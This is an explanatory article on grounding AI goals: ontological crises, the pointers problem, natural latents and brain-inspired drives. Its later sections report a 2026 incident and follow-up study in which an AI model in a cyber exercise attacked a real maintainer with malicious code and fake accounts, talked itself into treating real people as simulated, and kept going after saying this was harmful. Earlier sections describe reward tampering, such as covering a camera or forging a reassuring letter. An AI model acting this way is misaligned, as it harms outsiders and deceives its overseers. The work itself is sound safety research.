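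The old model gives no basis for choosing between 0.6 and 0.4, because whoever wrote the goal wasn't thinking about a third arrangement. A good record with the old "diamond" unit wouldn't help either, since the agent had never needed to tell the two crystals apart. "Harm" would probably split into many more new states than "diamond" does, and people would disagree about more of them.

### Satisfying a sensor

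An agent whose goal concerned only its sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the readings mean the same thing to it whichever model it uses. But such a goal has a well-known weakness. Suppose engineers tell the delivery robot to keep its "danger" unit at 0, and a camera sets the unit's value. The robot compares three plans for the day.

| Plan | Minutes with the unit at 1 | Minutes of actual danger |
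|---|---|---|
| Drive normally | 30 | 30 |
| Drive slowly | 10 | 10 |
| Cover the camera and drive normally | 0 | 30 |

Better grounding wouldn't remove the goal's incentive to cover the camera. If the unit refers to real hazards, a 0 is a mistake whenever the lens is covered and a truck is near, but that mistaken 0 satisfies the goal as well as a correct one. Extra sensors would make tampering harder but wouldn't reduce the incentive to do it.

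The engineers really wanted a goal about the last column. A robot with that goal would use its model to predict the danger each plan would cause, choose to drive slowly, and have a reason to keep its lens clean. However, its model would need to represent danger as something that can differ from the camera's reading. A model that had learned only to predict camera images might not do this, since the image from a covered lens is very easy to predict.

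### The pointers problem

Even if the right variable exists somewhere in the robot's model, the engineers have to find it and connect the goal to it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, called this the pointers problem in 2020. Wentworth argued that people's values depend on variables in their own models of the world, many of which they never observe. A donor to a distant hospital wants the patients to recover, but the only evidence the donor will ever see is a letter. An AI that forged a cheerful letter would fail the donor, who might never find out.

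The AI's model may have no variable that matches the donor's. A model that tracked every molecule in the hospital could predict the letter perfectly without containing anything that represented a patient. Sometimes the goal is about things that don't exist. If a person wants to please the ghosts of their ancestors, an accurate model would not include the ghosts, and no theory of reference can determine what the AI should do for that person instead.

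### Grounding as a learning problem

Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, treats finding out what another agent's symbols stand for as a practical learning problem. He imagines a detailed encyclopaedia in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script. It is nearly useless until someone finds a short text in both Linear A and English, which makes the whole encyclopaedia readable. The short text is enough only because the encyclopaedia's author had already connected the symbols to the same world English speakers live in. If a random process had produced the encyclopaedia, a translation that made it true would have to contain all the information itself.

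Even without a bilingual text, a reader can gather evidence about what a word means. In one of Armstrong's examples, "gavagai" means either "rabbit" or "cooked meal", and "snark" seems to mean "fur". If both meanings of "gavagai" start out equally likely, and fur is present with 95% of rabbits and 5% of meals, then seeing "gavagai" used once with "snark" makes "rabbit" 19 times as likely as "cooked meal". Seeing them together a second time makes it 361 times as likely. But this works only because the reader already has a good guess about "snark", as one would expect from Newman's argument.

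Armstrong's standard for a perfectly grounded symbol compares two expectations. Applied to the robot, an engineer would consider the "danger" unit perfectly grounded if, whatever the engineer had observed,

P(the unit reads 1) = P(there is danger).

The probability of danger and the probability of a reading of 1 rarely match in every situation. On a clear day, the engineer may put both at 10%. In fog, the chance of danger may still be 10%, but if the camera misses four hazards in five, the engineer should expect a reading of 1 only 2% of the time. Armstrong therefore asks what a symbol is grounded as, and in which contexts. Engineers can answer both questions by experiment.

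This approach helps people read a system more than it helps them set its goals. Another of Armstrong's examples is an agent that feels fear and disgust together only when it is cold. An observer can treat the combination as a symbol for "cold" and use it to predict the temperature, even if the agent has no concept of cold. But an engineer who wanted the agent to avoid cold would have no single unit to attach that goal to. Training it to avoid fear and disgust might produce an agent that still gets cold but no longer feels either emotion when it does.

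### Natural latents

Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell have looked for concepts that different minds could be expected to share, which would give a goal something stable to refer to. Their *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024) starts from the fact that children can learn a word from a handful of examples. If a word could stand for any yes-or-no function of a picture containing a million bits, identifying the right function would take 2^1,000,000 bits of evidence. Children must therefore have far fewer candidates in mind before they hear the word.

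The candidates that Wentworth and Lorell propose are natural latents. A latent is a variable that a mind infers instead of observing. If something has parts *X*₁ to *Xₙ*, a latent Λ is natural when it satisfies two conditions, at least approximately:

- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows Λ, the parts give no further information about one another, so P(*X*₁, …, *Xₙ* | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × … × P(*Xₙ* | Λ).
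- **Redundancy:** anyone can work out Λ while ignoring any one part, so H(Λ | all parts except *Xᵢ*) ≈ 0 for every *i*, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

The arrangement of atoms in a diamond comes close to meeting both conditions. Any small piece of the crystal is enough to work out the arrangement, so losing one piece doesn't prevent anyone from finding it. Someone who already knows the arrangement learns almost nothing more about one piece by examining another far away.

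These conditions make two minds' concepts match. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the parts, and each has a natural latent. Bob can recover his latent even if any one part is missing, so it consists of information that the parts share. Alice's latent satisfies mediation, so it contains everything the parts share. She can therefore work out Bob's latent from her own, and by the same argument he can work out hers from his.

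Wentworth and Lorell tried this on a standard dataset of about 150 irises, with four measurements of each flower. A program sorted the flowers into clusters twice, from different starting points, with one run standing in for Alice and the other for Bob. Each flower's cluster label was the latent, and its measurements were the parts. A label carried about 1.57 bits of information, roughly as much as a choice among three equally common groups. According to the theory, knowing one run's label should leave at most 0.366 bits of uncertainty about the other's in one direction and 0.444 in the other. The actual uncertainty was 0.222 bits in both directions, or about 14% of the information in a label.

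This was an easy test because both runs used the same program and the same four measurements, whereas an AI might divide the world into different features. Mediation held exactly only because the program assumes that measurements are independent within a cluster. Wentworth and Lorell only sketch a second model, which extends the idea to rigid objects. A teacup keeps its shape as it moves, and all its particles follow the same overall path, so "teacup" could refer to a cluster of shapes and "free fall" to a cluster of paths.

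If the theory is right, engineers could search the robot's model for a variable that meets the two conditions and matches their own concept of a truck, without relying on a label. The theory would help less in an ontological crisis. The matching argument assumes that both models make the same predictions, but an agent usually adopts a new model because its predictions are different. Wentworth and Lorell had found no satisfactory way to relax this assumption.

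### Objections from Byrnes and Demski

Steven Byrnes, who studies what AI safety researchers can learn from the brain, objected in the comments that learning concepts and attaching words to them are separate stages. A child who has seen several teddy bears has the concept before hearing the name. People end up with the same concepts because they have nearly the same learning algorithm and similar surroundings. Wentworth agreed, but replied that people's use of words is still evidence about which concepts they have. Byrnes also worried that solving concept learning would mostly help people build more powerful AI. Wentworth answered that recognising a natural latent is a long way from knowing how to learn one efficiently.

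Byrnes also doubted that anyone could describe human concepts except as whatever the human brain's algorithm produces. For example, "behind" implies a viewer, and "contaminate" implies someone with preferences. Wentworth pointed out that artificial vision networks also learn to detect edges, so at least some visual concepts aren't unique to the brain, but he largely accepted the objection for words that carry values. This is a serious problem for using natural latents to set goals, because "harm" is more like "contaminate" than "edge" in that it depends on preferences.

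Abram Demski's first objection was that a mind learns to predict its own experiences, so its whole model may be organised around its own point of view. People may describe the world from no particular viewpoint mainly because doing so helps them communicate, and an AI that learned only to predict its inputs would lack that reason. Wentworth replied that researchers need to understand shared concepts before unshared ones, and that unshared ones might be rare.

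Demski also argued that if a key step in a system's reasoning looks like gibberish, people who want to understand the system should conclude that they have failed, instead of setting that step aside. Wentworth thought it quite possible that AI systems would use such alien concepts, and largely agreed that, if so, these concepts would be the hardest part of the problem. Engineers could therefore connect "avoid danger" to the right variable and still be unable to check a plan, because some of its steps involve concepts nobody can translate.

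### How innate drives attach to learned concepts

In a 2022 series of posts on brain-like AI, Byrnes starts from how people come to want things. He divides the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, learns a model of the world from scratch. The other, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, has innate drives such as hunger and fear. The genome can't specify which pattern in the cortex will stand for spiders, because that pattern doesn't exist until the person has learned it. The genome is therefore in the same position as the designer in the pointers problem.

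Byrnes's solution is that the innate part has its own crude detectors. A detector for small, scuttling things, for example, might trigger fear directly. Other circuits then learn to predict that fear from the concepts active in the cortex at the time. Later, hearing that there is a spider in the next room can frighten someone even though the detector has registered nothing.

An engineer could copy this arrangement without finding or labeling the concept. It would also work better than a fixed translation with a new model of the world, because the detectors would keep supplying corrections after the concepts had changed. Building bodily needs into a machine relies on a similar mechanism.

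However, the drive may attach to the wrong concept. Suppose a robot predicts collisions by adding up a weight for each active concept, and "truck" and "engine noise" have always been active together before a collision. If training starts both weights at 0 and changes them equally, each ends up at 0.5, and together they give the correct prediction of 1. For a silent electric truck, the robot then predicts only 0.5. If it brakes only above 0.7, it will hit the truck, even if its concept of a truck is excellent.

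### Knowing that something is harmful

A system with a well-grounded concept of harm could use it to prevent harm, to cause harm, or only to answer questions about harm, just as a chess player who understands losing can use that understanding to lose on purpose. Understanding a concept doesn't determine how a system will act on it, so engineers who test only the system's understanding may be badly wrong about its behavior.

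An incident in July 2026 shows how much they can differ. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with access to the real internet. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, a real person with no part in the exercise. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

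During the incident, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped it. They replayed the situation in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting as many as 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about what it was doing. After about four clarifications, the model said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. When left to continue after all 16, it still did so in all 25 runs.

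An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better. When the researchers added it to the 16 clarifications, the model continued in only three of 25 runs. The evidence about harm had changed the model's answers, but its actions changed only when the summary also included the instruction. Engineers therefore can't assume that a model will act on a judgement it is able to make.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued even though they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on how the question was worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

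None of this tests grounding directly. A model can correctly answer that an action is harmful whether its concept refers to harm or only to what people call harmful. The evidence also comes largely from the models' answers and written reasoning, which may not reveal what determined their actions. At least three explanations are possible, and better grounding would help with only some of them.

The models may not have used the concept of harm during the task. Depending on the model, they reasoned about real-world harm in 11% to 57% of the runs where they continued the attack. If a model used its "harm" representation only to answer questions, then the process that chose its actions worked without a representation of harm.

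The model may instead have understood harm but misjudged whether the maintainer was a real person. It often argued that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. Better grounding of "real person" might not have fixed this. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which suggests that the model was reasoning towards permission to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about training to confirm it.

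Finally, the model may have represented the harm correctly but given it too little weight. In that case, improving the concept would not help, and training would have to change how the model uses it.

Later Claude models did better in a separate set of 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether they had become more reluctant to cause harm or better at recognising a test. Among the OpenAI models tested, the rate rose with each newer model, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra usually concluded, though, that the results of its actions were fabricated.
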